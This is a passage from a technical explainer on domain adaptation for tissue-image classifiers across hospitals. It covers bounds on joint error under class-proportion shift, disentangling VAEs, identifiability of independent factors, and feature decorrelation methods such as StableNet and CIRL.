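The disagreement is the average difference between the two domains' best labelling rules, computed on whichever domain gives the smaller value. For the flip with independent features, the first two terms of the bound are zero and the disagreement is 1, so the bound allows the 100% error that occurs.

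Matching p(z) can force errors when the mix of classes differs. Suppose half the source patches contain tumour but only a tenth of the target patches do. If the features match exactly, the classifier predicts "tumour" at the same rate in both hospitals. If that rate is 50%, at least 40% of its target predictions are wrong, and if it is 10%, at least 40% of its source predictions are. Rates in between divide the errors between the two hospitals. However good the features are, the two error rates therefore add up to at least 0.4.

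Zhao and colleagues prove a general version for two classes:

source error + target error ≥ ½ ( d(labels) − d(features) )²

Here d is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the domains, which runs from 0 to 1. Its square is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. The bound applies when the labels differ at least as much as the features. A shared classifier's predictions cannot differ more between domains than its inputs do, so any further difference between the true labels has to appear as errors.

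In the tumour example the formula gives 0.07, much less than the 0.4 from direct counting. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest, and it is zero even in their example of reversed labels, because the two domains there have the same class proportions. They also prove that using a separate extractor for each domain does not help, so the limit applies to Feature Restoration as well.

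Better alignment of feature distributions raises the lowest possible joint error, but a classifier that starts well above that minimum may still improve. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) therefore slightly overstates the result when it says "the better the alignment of feature distributions, the worse the joint error". *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) concludes more safely that the joint error can never be zero when features match and class proportions differ.

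The experiments are consistent with this explanation. Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on pairs of digit datasets with different class proportions. DANN learns features that prevent a second network from telling the domains apart. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then declined gradually, while source accuracy kept rising. Overtraining could also have contributed to the decline, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of the class proportions.

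A change in the mix of classes can also make independent features dependent. If two independent binary features are each 1 half the time, and a patch contains tumour exactly when both are 1, then 25% of patches contain tumour. Suppose that at a second hospital 50% of patches contain tumour, but tumour and healthy tissue each look the same as before. The extractor still computes both features correctly, yet each feature is now 1 in two thirds of patches and the total correlation has risen from zero to 0.03 nats. Adding TC(q) to the adaptation loss would push the extractor to distort features that were already correct.

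One response is to match the feature distribution within each class, p(z | y), and let p(z) change with the class proportions. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) treats this as a different alignment target from matching p(z), and argues that the right choice depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. A tumour changes how tissue looks, so the label causes the input and matching within classes is the natural choice. However, this requires labels from the target domain or a reliable substitute for them.

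Koç, Soen and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Adaptation and Entanglement*, give a name to the mismatch between features and labels. Their "entanglement" is unrelated to disentangled representations, as a footnote in the paper warns, and features can be perfectly independent and still entangled in this sense. It comes from optimal transport, which looks for the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. The average cost of doing so is the Wasserstein distance, and the cheapest plan pairs source outputs with target outputs. Entanglement is the average difference between the labels that go with the paired outputs. Their bound is

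target error ≤ source error + Wasserstein distance between outputs + entanglement

In the flip example, the classifier's outputs have the same distribution in both domains, so the distance is zero. Each output is paired with an identical one that has the opposite label, so the entanglement is 1.

Koç and colleagues trained networks to minimise the first two terms and then used target labels to estimate the third. The distances between outputs in the table are their reported objective minus the source loss.

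| Shift and type of network | Difference in class proportions | Distance between outputs | Entanglement | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS digits, convolutional | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 91.7% |
| MNIST to USPS digits, fully connected | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 74.3% |
| MNIST to MNIST-M digits, convolutional | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 70.7% |
| SVHN to MNIST digits, convolutional | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 64.8% |
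| Portraits, 1905–1974 to 1974–2013, fully connected | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs to corrupted ones, convolutional | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 9.7% |

The clearest failure is on the portraits, which the network sorts into male and female. The outputs match almost perfectly, yet the average loss is 0.29 on the target and 0.09 on the source. In separate runs with a different loss function, alignment lowered target accuracy on this task from 83.5% to 77.9%. The failure on the corrupted photographs is worse but less clear, because the outputs never came close to matching. The same network scored 87.2% on these photographs when it trained with labels from both domains, so a good classifier did exist.

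Koç and colleagues conclude that target accuracy correlates strongly with entanglement. The bound partly guarantees this, because entanglement has to be large when the source error is low, the outputs match and the target error is high. The measurements therefore show how often alignment pairs the wrong classes, but not why this happens for one network and not another.

They also prove that entanglement stays small if the classes occur in similar proportions and a chain of small steps connects the source to the target, with each class moving only slightly at each step. A slowly ageing scanner might produce such a gradual shift. A hospital that buys a different scanner model has less reason to expect one, and it cannot measure the entanglement without target labels.

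## Autoencoders that learn independent latent factors

Eastwood and colleagues cited the β-VAE for their proposed remedy. This autoencoder learns from unlabelled images, so a hospital could train one on its source slides before storing any histograms.

### The variational autoencoder

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image x into a short vector z, its code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from the code. The coordinates of z, called latent variables, are the features. Many models use about ten.

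In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder gives each coordinate a mean and a standard deviation, then draws a value from that Gaussian distribution. Write q(z | x) for the resulting distribution of codes for one image. The model also has a prior p(z), usually a standard Gaussian with independent coordinates. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over images:

loss = reconstruction error + KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

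The KL term pulls the code of every image towards the same random noise, while the decoder needs codes that differ between images. The β-VAE multiplies the KL term by a number β greater than 1.

It is not obvious why this should make features independent, because the KL term looks at one image at a time. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, explain it by averaging over the data set. If q(z) is the distribution of codes for all images together, then

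average KL = I(x; z) + KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) )

I(x; z) is the mutual information between image and code, or how much the code reveals about the image. The prior is independent, so the total-correlation identity from the previous section splits the second part again:

KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) ) = TC(z) + Σ_j KL( q(z_j) ‖ p(z_j) )

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, derived all three parts of the VAE's KL term together and attributed the β-VAE's success to its stronger penalty on total correlation, which measures dependence between features. Raising β also strengthens the penalty on the information the features carry about the input.

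Both papers therefore penalise total correlation separately. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE keeps the ordinary VAE loss and adds γ · TC(z), where γ sets the penalty's strength. Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE multiplies only the total correlation term by β. *Variational Mutual Information Maximization Framework for VAE Latent Codes* (2020) points out that the two objectives are identical when γ = β − 1. So the methods differ only in how they estimate total correlation.

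### Estimating total correlation

Computing total correlation directly requires the density q(z), which is an average over the whole training set. FactorVAE avoids this by turning the problem into one of classification:

1. Encode a batch of images and draw one code for each.
2. Encode a second batch and shuffle each coordinate separately across it. Every coordinate keeps its marginal distribution, but a shuffled code combines values from different images, so the dependence disappears.
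3. Train a second network, the discriminator, to output the probability D(z) that a code is real and not shuffled.
4. Estimate total correlation as the average of log( D(z) / (1 − D(z)) ) over real codes, and update the encoder to reduce it.

Step 4 works because the best possible discriminator outputs q(z) / (q(z) + q̄(z)), where q̄ is the product of the marginals. D / (1 − D) then equals q(z) / q̄(z), and the average of its logarithm over real codes is total correlation by definition. In the earlier example of two binary features that are always equal, real codes are (0, 0) or (1, 1) with probability ½ each, while shuffling produces all four combinations with probability ¼ each. The best discriminator gives a real code a ⅔ probability of being real. The ratio is therefore 2, and its logarithm is 1 bit, the correct total correlation.

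Kim and Mnih found that their discriminator consistently underestimated total correlation. The true value still fell during training, so the estimate was good enough for learning. It would be much less suitable for checking whether features are independent enough to align separately, since an underestimate makes them look more independent than they are.

β-TCVAE needs no second network. It estimates the density of each code from the M images in the batch,

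q(z) ≈ ( 1 / (N · M) ) Σ_j q(z | x_j)

where N is the size of the training set. The factor 1/N corrects for the fact that the batch always includes the image that produced the code, and that image usually contributes most of the density. The estimate is biased, and it requires an encoder that adds noise. An ordinary classifier computes its features without noise, so only the shuffling method carries over to it directly.

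### What the penalties cost

Kim and Mnih compared FactorVAE with the β-VAE on 2D Shapes, a set of small images of simple shapes with known size, position and orientation. To score disentanglement, they fixed one factor, found the feature that then varied least, and checked how reliably this feature identified the factor. At the same reconstruction error of about 45, FactorVAE averaged about 0.82 and the β-VAE 0.73. On the more complex 3D Shapes, the two models' best average scores were similar, but FactorVAE had a lower reconstruction error (3,515 compared with 3,570). On both data sets, FactorVAE's reconstruction error was only slightly higher than an ordinary VAE's.

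Chen and colleagues found that β-TCVAE gave a better trade-off between disentanglement and fit to the data than the β-VAE. At high β, the β-VAE lost too much information for its features to be useful.

Even when a model penalises only total correlation, we still need to check what the code retains. An encoder that ignores the image and outputs independent noise has a total correlation of zero. Reconstruction error guards against this extreme, but it gives no extra weight to the pixels that matter for the diagnosis. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) placed simple shapes on backgrounds cut from Munch's *The Scream*, and the shapes were missing from the reconstructions it examined. A VAE trained on tissue slides could lose the outlines of nuclei in the same way.

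### Infinitely many independent representations

Even with no loss of information and a total correlation of exactly zero, the features may be the wrong ones. In an earlier example, the sum and difference of two independent standard Gaussian factors, z₁ and z₂, were independent too. The reason is that the factors' joint density depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the origin, so rotating the pair leaves it unchanged. A turn of 45 degrees gives the sum and difference, rescaled to variance 1:

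(z₁ + z₂) / √2 and (z₁ − z₂) / √2

A decoder that first turns the pair back and then continues as before produces the same images, so we cannot tell from the images which pair is the true one.

The problem is older than VAEs. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent signals from mixtures of them. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains that if the mixing is linear, the signals can be recovered as long as they are non-Gaussian. For nonlinear mixing, *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998; fuller journal version 1999) shows that there are infinitely many solutions unless the mixing function is restricted.

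*Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) describes the Darmois construction, which builds a false solution from the data without using the true factors. The first feature is the brightness of any pixel. The second is another pixel's rank in brightness among all images in which the first pixel has the same value. This rank is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the first pixel's value, so the two features are independent. If independence were the only test, any single pixel could therefore count as a true factor.

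Locatello and colleagues proved a version of this result for disentanglement. For any independent factors with a density, infinitely many invertible maps leave the joint distribution unchanged while making every new feature depend on every original factor. The proof uses the construction from the previous section that rotates independent features without changing their joint distribution. If the rotation matrix has no zero entries, every factor enters every feature, and infinitely many rotations meet this condition. For each resulting map, a decoder that first reverses the map generates the same images. A method that uses only images cannot distinguish these models, so it will be wrong about at least one of them.

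The theorem places no restrictions on the generator, so it does not rule out success on real images if the network's design happens to favour the right solution. Locatello and colleagues call such a preference an inductive bias.

### Seeds, hyperparameters and independence in practice

To find out how often existing methods succeed, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 14,000 models. They tested six VAE variants, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, on eight data sets with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds each. All models used the same convolutional architecture and ten features.

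The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A run with a good seed and a poor penalty strength often beat one with a bad seed and a good penalty strength. Chen and colleagues had already seen milder variation between runs of β-TCVAE, with about half scoring well and the rest sometimes poorly.

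Reconstruction error, estimated total correlation and the other quantities available without labels did not reliably predict the disentanglement scores, so a developer could not reliably use them to spot unlucky runs. Transferring a good setting from another data set helped little. Judged by the same score on both data sets, the transferred setting matched or beat a random choice in 59.6% of trials.

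The results for independence were better, in that the penalties generally produced sampled codes with little correlation. However, people who use a VAE's features usually take the encoder's means, without the sampling noise, and in many models the means were much more strongly correlated. For β-VAE and β-TCVAE, a stronger penalty even increased the total correlation of the means. The study estimated total correlation by fitting a Gaussian, which detects only linear dependence, so the true dependence may be higher.

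A formula in Wang and colleagues' survey of disentanglement helps to explain the difference:

covariance of sampled codes = covariance of means + average noise variance

The encoder's noise is independent across coordinates, so it adds to their variances but not to their covariances. Suppose two means each have variance 0.01 and a correlation of 0.9, and the encoder adds noise with variance 0.99 to each. The sampled codes then have a correlation of only 0.009, so the noise hides the dependence between the means.

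A penalty on sampled codes does not justify storing separate histograms of the means for per-feature alignment. A hospital could align the sampled codes instead, but its classifier would then have to work with noisy inputs. It could also penalise the means directly, as DIP-VAE-I, one of the six variants, does. DIP-VAE-I kept the means nearly uncorrelated, though not necessarily independent.

### Which kind of disentanglement the objection affects

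The impossibility results concern axis alignment. Under these results, a model can still find independent features, but there are too many sets of them. The identity behind per-feature alignment holds for any independent source features, including rotated mixtures.

A model trained only for independence need not lose information. A normalising flow, for example, is an invertible network that gives each image a code with a simple, usually Gaussian, distribution. Simon and colleagues show that a flow's loss contains the same total-correlation term as a VAE's. But ordinary flows fail to separate the true factors. A flow would be an attractive choice if alignment needed only independence at the source.

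However, the identity also contains the total correlation of the target features, which depends on the choice of factors. Suppose nucleus size and stain strength are independent standard Gaussians at the source hospital, and a new scanner doubles the stain's contrast, raising its variance from 1 to 4. If one feature encodes stain strength alone, halving that feature removes the shift completely. If the features are instead 45-degree mixtures of size and stain strength, each now has variance 2.5, and their correlation is −0.6. Rescaling each to variance 1 makes both marginals match the source, but the correlation remains, leaving a total correlation of 0.22 nats.

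Both sets of features were independent in the source domain. Only the axis-aligned set stayed independent in the target domain, because the scanner changed just one factor. Adding a total correlation penalty to the adaptation loss could remove the correlation between the mixtures, but every rotation of the corrected features would satisfy that loss equally well, and the source classifier needs one particular rotation. Features must therefore capture the right factors to keep the same meaning across domains and to stay independent when a single factor changes.

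### Learning from pairs of images

One response to the impossibility results is to train on more than isolated images. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) train on pairs of images that share some factors and differ in others, such as two nearby video frames. The pairs don't need labels showing which factors changed.

Their method, Ada-GVAE, modifies the β-VAE as follows:

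1. Encode both images and compute, for each coordinate, the KL divergence between its two distributions.
2. Set a threshold halfway between the smallest and largest of these divergences.
3. Treat the coordinates below the threshold as shared, and replace their two means and two variances with the averages.
4. Decode both images from the resulting codes and train on the usual loss.

Averaging gives each shared coordinate the same distribution for both images, so the remaining coordinates have to encode whatever differs between the images.

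The accompanying theorem guarantees recovery of the true factors, apart from their order and a separate transformation of each one. It assumes that:

- the factors are independent, continuous and identically distributed;
- the generator is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse;
- every pair differs in the same known number of factors, with new values drawn from the original distribution;
- for each factor, the sets of shared factors in two random pairs have some chance of overlapping in that factor alone;
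- the data are unlimited and the model fits them exactly.

The overlap condition is demanding. With five factors, two sets of shared factors can overlap in exactly one factor only if each pair differs in at least two. But in the experiments, the method worked best when few factors changed. The argument probably extends to overlaps among more than two pairs, which would cover a change in a single factor, but the theorem as stated does not cover that case.

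In experiments on five data sets with known factors, Ada-GVAE scored consistently higher than the unsupervised methods. It remained competitive even when the experimenters used the true factors to select the best unsupervised models. They selected the Ada-GVAE models by reconstruction loss alone, so using pairs also largely solved the problem of choosing a good run.

The pairs suggested in the previous section are scans of the same slide on two scanners. The scans in each pair share all the tissue factors and differ only in how the scanners recorded them. These pairs can help separate tissue from recording, but they cannot separate nucleus size from cell density, because both are the same within every pair. Separating those two would require pairs in which only some of the tissue factors change.

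### Using an additional variable

In the scanner example, the 45-degree mixtures are independent on the first scanner but correlated on the second. If we know which scanner produced each image, we can rule out the mixtures by requiring the features to be independent on both scanners.

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into the identifiable VAE (iVAE) in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*. It replaces the fixed prior p(z) with p(z | u), where u is an observed variable such as a class label or a time index. The identifiability guarantee assumes that the factors are independent once u is known, that u changes their distributions in enough different ways, and that different factor values give different images before noise is added. The noise must be independent of the factors, and each factor's distribution must belong to an exponential family, a broad class that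 includes the Gaussian.

Under these conditions, the model recovers the factors up to a transformation of each one and a possible linear mixing. The mixing is only a reordering if, roughly speaking, u changes more about the factors than their means. In the Gaussian example, if the second scanner only shifted the average stain strength, the 45-degree mixtures would be independent on both scanners, so knowing the scanner would not help identify the original factors. A later section covers identification from several domains.

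The iVAE is also limited for per-feature alignment because, as *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes, its prior cannot represent any dependence between factors that remains once u is known. If u is the diagnosis, nucleus size and cell density must be independent within tumour tissue, which is doubtful when both increase as a tumour becomes more aggressive. Even if they are independent within each diagnosis, they can still be dependent across all patches, so the hospital would have to align them within each diagnosis, which again requires target labels or a substitute.

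### Restricting the generator

The remaining reply is to rule out false solutions by limiting how factors may affect an image. A small change in one factor moves the image in some direction in the space of pixel values. Functional orthogonality requires the directions for different factors to be perpendicular at every point:

(∂f / ∂z_i) · (∂f / ∂z_j) = 0 for i ≠ j

where f is the generator. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* introduced a measure of how far a generator departs from this condition. Under certain assumptions, it showed that false solutions built by the Darmois construction or by rotation violate the condition while the true generator satisfies it. Excluding these families still leaves open whether others exist.

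Simon and colleagues (2026) prove that, with further conditions, the true factors are the only solution, up to their order and a separate transformation of each. Orthogonality alone is not enough. A ball's position on a field, for example, has perpendicular effects in both Cartesian coordinates and polar ones. They give two ways of settling the choice:

| Result | Condition on the factors |
|---|---|
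| First proposition | They are independent, and at most one is Gaussian |
| Second proposition | They may be dependent, but they have bounded ranges and every combination of values within those ranges is possible |

The exception for Gaussians comes from the same rotation problem, since rotating perpendicular directions leaves them perpendicular. Both results also require a smooth (real-analytic), invertible generator that behaves well at the edges of the factors' ranges. A further condition is that any interaction between factors must be visible when the factors vary one at a time.

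They tested the theory with 720 normalising flows on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. All the models fitted the data about equally well. Those without the constraint failed to recover the factors, while those with it often recovered them almost perfectly, whether or not the factors were independent. They built the data to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the results are good evidence for the theorem when those assumptions hold.

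The same theory may explain why VAEs often do better than the impossibility results might suggest. A standard encoder adds independent noise to each coordinate. If the noise is stronger on one of two coordinates, rotating them by 45 degrees would make their noise correlated, which the encoder cannot produce. The loss can therefore favour some rotations over others, even though the prior is the same under all of them. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Better Understanding of Disentangled Representations via Mutual Information*, found that giving the encoder correlated noise reduced disentanglement in ordinary VAEs, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE.

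Simon and colleagues made a similar change to the β-VAE, giving it a more flexible encoder distribution while keeping the pressure towards independence. The DCI disentanglement score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on 2D Shapes and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3D Shapes. The flexible encoder may also be harder to train, but together the two studies suggest that the total-correlation penalty alone does not explain disentanglement.

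Tissue images may not satisfy the orthogonality condition. Enlarging a nucleus darkens the pixels around its edge, and a stronger stain darkens the whole nucleus, including its edge. The two effects are therefore not perpendicular, so the theorem would not cover nucleus size and stain strength as separate factors. Simon and colleagues treat orthogonality as part of the definition of a factor, which is consistent, but factors defined this way need not be the ones a pathologist would name. They also say that enforcing the condition efficiently on high-dimensional data is still an open problem.

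## Removing dependence between the features of a classifier

A VAE can lose details needed for diagnosis. An alternative is to use an ordinary classifier, whose training already favours features that predict the label, and remove the dependence between those features.

Researchers remove dependence between a classifier's features for two separate reasons. Some want to make per-feature alignment more reliable, as Eastwood and colleagues proposed. Others want to stop the classifier from relying on spurious cues, which are features that correlate with the label only because of how the data were collected. If a hospital stained most of its tumour slides more strongly than its other slides, a network could learn to treat dark staining as a sign of tumour and then fail at a hospital that stains all its slides alike. Removing these cues requires no target data and doesn't involve matching distributions.

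### Weighting the training images

*Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) introduced StableNet, a method meant to stop a classifier from relying on spurious cues. In the paper's example, most of the dogs in the training set are in water, so the features for dogs and for water rise and fall together, and the classifier uses both. Nothing in the data marks water as irrelevant, so StableNet tries to remove the dependence between every pair of features by changing how much each training image counts.

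Suppose 100 training images consist of 45 dogs in water, 45 cats on land, 5 dogs on land and 5 cats in water. If each dog on land and each cat in water gets a weight of 5, and every other image gets a weight of 5/9, all four combinations are equally common in the weighted data. Animal and background are then independent.

A network has hundreds of continuous features, so StableNet has to learn the weights by gradient descent, using a measure of dependence. Covariance alone would miss nonlinear dependence, as in the earlier example where z₁ takes the values −1, 0 and 1 and z₂ is its square. StableNet therefore passes each feature through several random functions, known as random Fourier features:

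u(z) = √2 cos(ωz + φ)

It draws ω from a standard Gaussian and φ uniformly between 0 and 2π, then computes covariances between the transformed features. In the example, cos(z₁) always equals cos(z₂), so the transformed features are perfectly correlated even though the raw ones are uncorrelated. In general, two variables are independent exactly when no bounded function of one correlates with any bounded function of the other. Cosines with enough different frequencies and shifts can be used in place of all those functions. Zhang and colleagues consider five cosines per feature sufficient in practice.

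The weights solve

w* = argmin Σ_{i<j} ‖ C_ij(w) ‖²

where C_ij(w) is the matrix of weighted covariances between the transforms of feature i and those of feature j, and ‖·‖² adds up its squared entries. The weights must be positive and average 1. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the weights fixed and train the extractor and classifier on the weighted classification loss.
2. Keep the network fixed and update the weights to reduce the covariances.

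A single batch is too small to show how features depend on one another across the whole data set, so StableNet also stores running averages of earlier features and sample weights and adds them to each new batch. After training, the network classifies new images without the sample weights.

One could instead add the dependence measure to the classification loss and train the features to reduce it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multi-Interest Network with Stable Learning*, advise against this for recommender systems that represent each user by several interest vectors. In the system they examined, dependence between the vectors rose with accuracy early in training, so penalising it directly could slow learning. Later, dependence kept rising while accuracy on held-out data stalled and began to fall. They used sample weights to limit dependence more gently.

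### StableNet's results

Zhang and colleagues tested StableNet on images from domains it had not been trained on. The PACS dataset contains seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, VLCS combines four photograph collections, and NICO shows objects in different contexts. In the unbalanced settings, one training domain supplied five times as many images as each of the others.

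| Benchmark and setting | Plain ResNet-18 | Best competing method | StableNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, balanced | 79.9% | 85.2% | 84.7% |
| PACS, unbalanced | 72.9% | 76.1% | 79.7% |
| VLCS, balanced | 72.5% | 76.2% | 77.7% |
| VLCS, unbalanced | 61.5% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| NICO, unbalanced, domains differ by class | 51.7% | 57.6% | 59.8% |

The best evidence that StableNet reduces reliance on spurious cues comes from experiments with digits on photographic backgrounds. Each digit had a dominant background in training, which appeared with a different digit in testing. With random backgrounds, StableNet beat a plain network by only 0.4 points. Its lead grew to 1.6 points when the dominant background made up half of each class's training images, and to 9.4 points at 95%. A method that only improved training in general would be less likely to show this pattern.

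On NICO, a version that removed only linear correlation did worse than the full method, so the Fourier step contributes to the gains. Zhang and colleagues also report that they could not train VAE-based models that outperformed the plain ResNet-18. They argue that disentanglement changes what the features mean, whereas weighting does not. However, *Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models* (2025), which reuses the Fourier step to remove data from trained models, warns that the step may scatter the information that separates the classes across many dimensions.

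Per-feature alignment needs independent features, which StableNet does not provide. StableNet's features are closer to independent only in the weighted source data. Even there, it compares features only in pairs, so it can miss dependence among three or more. The first hospital could store weighted histograms, but the second hospital's slides have no weights, so the total correlation of their features would remain.

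### Which features the weights select

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, explain the benefit of weighting as a form of feature selection. They assume covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of the input variables X changes between domains but the relation between X and the outcome Y does not. Their central concept is the minimal stable variable set, the smallest set of variables S for which

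E[Y | S] = E[Y | X]

In other words, knowing the variables outside S would not change the expected outcome. In the dog example, S would contain features of the animal but not of the water.

The procedure they analyse first finds weights under which all the variables in X are independent and have mean zero, and then fits a weighted linear regression. With perfect weights and unlimited data, every variable outside S gets a coefficient of zero. The weights depend only on X, so the expected value of Y given X still depends only on S. After weighting, a variable outside S is independent of S and therefore uncorrelated with Y. Since it is also uncorrelated with the other predictors, its coefficient is zero. This holds even if Y depends on S in a nonlinear way.

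The guarantee for variables inside S is weaker. It covers only some choices of weights, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge rare exceptions. For example, if Y is the product of two variables, neither is correlated with Y once they are independent with mean zero, so the regression discards both.

The theory also requires every combination of values to be possible in the training data. If no training image shows a dog on land, weighting the images cannot add one. In the first invented hospital, where the two features were always equal, no weights could make them independent.

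Xu and colleagues compare two ways of finding the weights. DWR minimises the squared covariances between pairs of variables, so it removes only linear dependence. SRDO shuffles each variable separately, as FactorVAE does, and estimates the ratio of the shuffled density to the original. Weighting by this ratio, the ideal weight, removes every kind of dependence. In simulations with ten variables, five of them stable, both methods identified the stable ones better than standard feature selection. When the outcome came from a small neural network and the spurious correlation was strong, DWR failed and SRDO did much better.

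These results apply to regression and two-class problems but may not extend to more classes, so they do not directly explain StableNet's gains on the seven classes of PACS. They also assume that the variables are fixed, whereas StableNet's features change throughout training.

The tumour task has only two classes, but a new scanner can violate the other assumptions. If the scanner changes the features that the same tissue produces, the relation between features and diagnosis may change too, and some feature vectors may lie outside the range seen in training. Weighting could stop a classifier from using stain strength as a shortcut, but it would not correct a distorted measurement of nuclear size.

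### The cost of uneven weights

Weighting also uses the data less efficiently. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which equals the number of samples when all weights are equal. In the example with 100 dogs and cats it is 36, because the ten exceptions carry half the total weight. Estimates from the weighted data are therefore about as noisy as those from 36 equally weighted images.

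Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* that the problem is worst when stable variables are strongly correlated. Nuclear size and cell density, for example, may both be real signs of a tumour and usually rise together. Making them independent would mean giving large weights to the few patches where one is high and the other is low, even though classification does not require them to be independent. *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (2022) addresses the same problem by combining weighting with a constraint that keeps few variables.

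The remedy of Yu and colleagues is to learn ten sets of weights from different random starting points and average them. For linear decorrelation, the valid solutions form a convex set, so an average of valid solutions is also valid. With K sets, the expected squared error of the weights has three parts:

error = bias² + variance / K + (K − 1) / K × covariance between sets

Averaging shrinks the variance term. It helps most when the sets differ from one another, and it cannot remove a bias that they share.

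The table gives the average prediction error across simulated test domains when the stable variables were strongly correlated. Lower is better.

| Method | 1,000 samples | 2,000 samples | 15,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares, no weights | 0.393 | 0.388 | 0.382 |
| DWR | 0.600 | 0.464 | 0.391 |
| DWR, averaged weights | 0.507 | 0.407 | 0.375 |
| Sparse Variable Independence | 0.376 | 0.380 | 0.409 |
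| Sparse Variable Independence, averaged weights | 0.359 | 0.376 | 0.340 |

Averaging the weights helped in every column, but with 1,000 or 2,000 samples, removing all the correlations with DWR still gave worse results than ordinary least squares, which leaves them in place. In a harder test, where the unstable variables were also strongly correlated, averaging lowered DWR's error only from 0.861 to 0.853, compared with 0.602 for least squares. On real data, including house prices and census records, averaging reduced the error of the weighting methods in most cases.

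Having many features also makes dependence harder to remove. Yu and colleagues consider a strict version of DWR that sets all weighted means and covariances to zero. They show that if it has a solution, it has infinitely many when n exceeds p(p + 1)/2 + 1, where n is the number of samples and p the number of variables. For ResNet-18's 512 features, the threshold is 131,329 samples. With fewer samples than this, the conditions outnumber the weights and generally have no exact solution. PACS has 9,991 images, and StableNet's Fourier transforms add many more conditions, so with a data set of this size StableNet can reduce the dependence between features but probably not eliminate it.

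### Decorrelating features under changes of style

Training the extractor itself to produce uncorrelated features avoids uneven weights. Lv, Liang and colleagues (2022) do this with CIRL, the method they present in *Causality Inspired Representation Learning for Domain Generalization*, which also aims to remove spurious cues. In their example, a network trained on images where giraffes always stand on grass may come to rely on the grass. CIRL aims to learn features that do not depend on style, are jointly independent and contain everything relevant to the class.

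CIRL also uses a Fourier transform, but it applies it to the image, splitting it into waves with an amplitude (how strong each wave is) and a phase (where its peaks lie). The phase mostly preserves the objects, while the amplitude carries low-level properties of the image. Training then works as follows:

1. Mix the image's amplitudes with those of a random training image, keep the phase, and rebuild the image. The result shows the same object in a different style.
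2. Compute the features of a batch of originals and of their altered versions.
3. Form the matrix C, where C_ij is the correlation between feature i on the originals and feature j on the altered images.
4. Add the loss ½ ‖C − I‖² to the classification loss, where I is the identity matrix.

Pushing the diagonal of C towards 1 makes each feature respond in the same way to both versions of an image. Pushing the other entries towards 0 makes different features uncorrelated. A separate network finds the features that contribute least to classification, and CIRL trains a second classifier on them so that they too carry information about the class.

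The paper describes the resulting features as jointly independent, but its loss contains only correlations, so it can miss nonlinear dependence. The paper's measure of independence is also based on C, so it cannot detect what the loss misses. Small batches make even the correlations hard to estimate. With 16 images, the batch size on PACS, two independent features typically have a sample correlation of about ±0.26, so the loss gives useful guidance only over many batches.

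On PACS, CIRL reached 86.3% with a ResNet-18, compared with 79.9% for ordinary training. But FACT, an earlier method that changes image styles in the same way, had already reached 85.7%. CIRL's lead over FACT was also small on digits (82.5% to 81.5%) and on household and office objects (67.1% to 66.6%).

The ablation on PACS separates the parts of CIRL:

| Parts in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Style changes | 85.0% |
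| Decorrelation | 83.1% |
| Style changes and decorrelation | 85.4% |
| Decorrelation and the second classifier | 84.6% |
| All three | 86.3% |

Decorrelation alone improves on ordinary training by about three points, but adds only 0.4 on average once the style changes are in place. Accuracy then rose by three points on sketches and fell by almost two on paintings. The figures are averages of three runs without any measure of spread, so the 0.4 points could be due to chance. Showing the network more styles can provide most of CIRL's benefit, and would probably help with a new scanner too, whether or not the features depend on one another.

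### Aligning along principal components

Per-feature alignment can also use a new set of coordinates chosen after training. *Test-Time Adaptation for Regression by Subspace Alignment* (Adachi, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2024) does this to adapt networks that predict a number, such as a person's age, using unlabelled target data and a summary of the source features.

They found that the features of such networks are highly redundant. In a network that estimates age from faces, 2,041 of the 2,048 features varied across the source images but spanned only 76 dimensions. In one that reads house numbers, 353 features varied and spanned 14 dimensions. Aligning the original features one at a time puts most of the effort into directions that hardly affect the output. It can also fail numerically, because the Gaussian KL divergence divides by variances that may be zero.

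Their method, Significant-Subspace Alignment (SSA), has four steps:

1. Compute the covariance matrix of the source features and find its principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the features vary most.
2. Store the mean, the top K directions v_d and the variance λ_d along each. The default K is 100.
3. Project the target features onto the stored directions and compute the mean μ_d and variance σ_d² of each coordinate.
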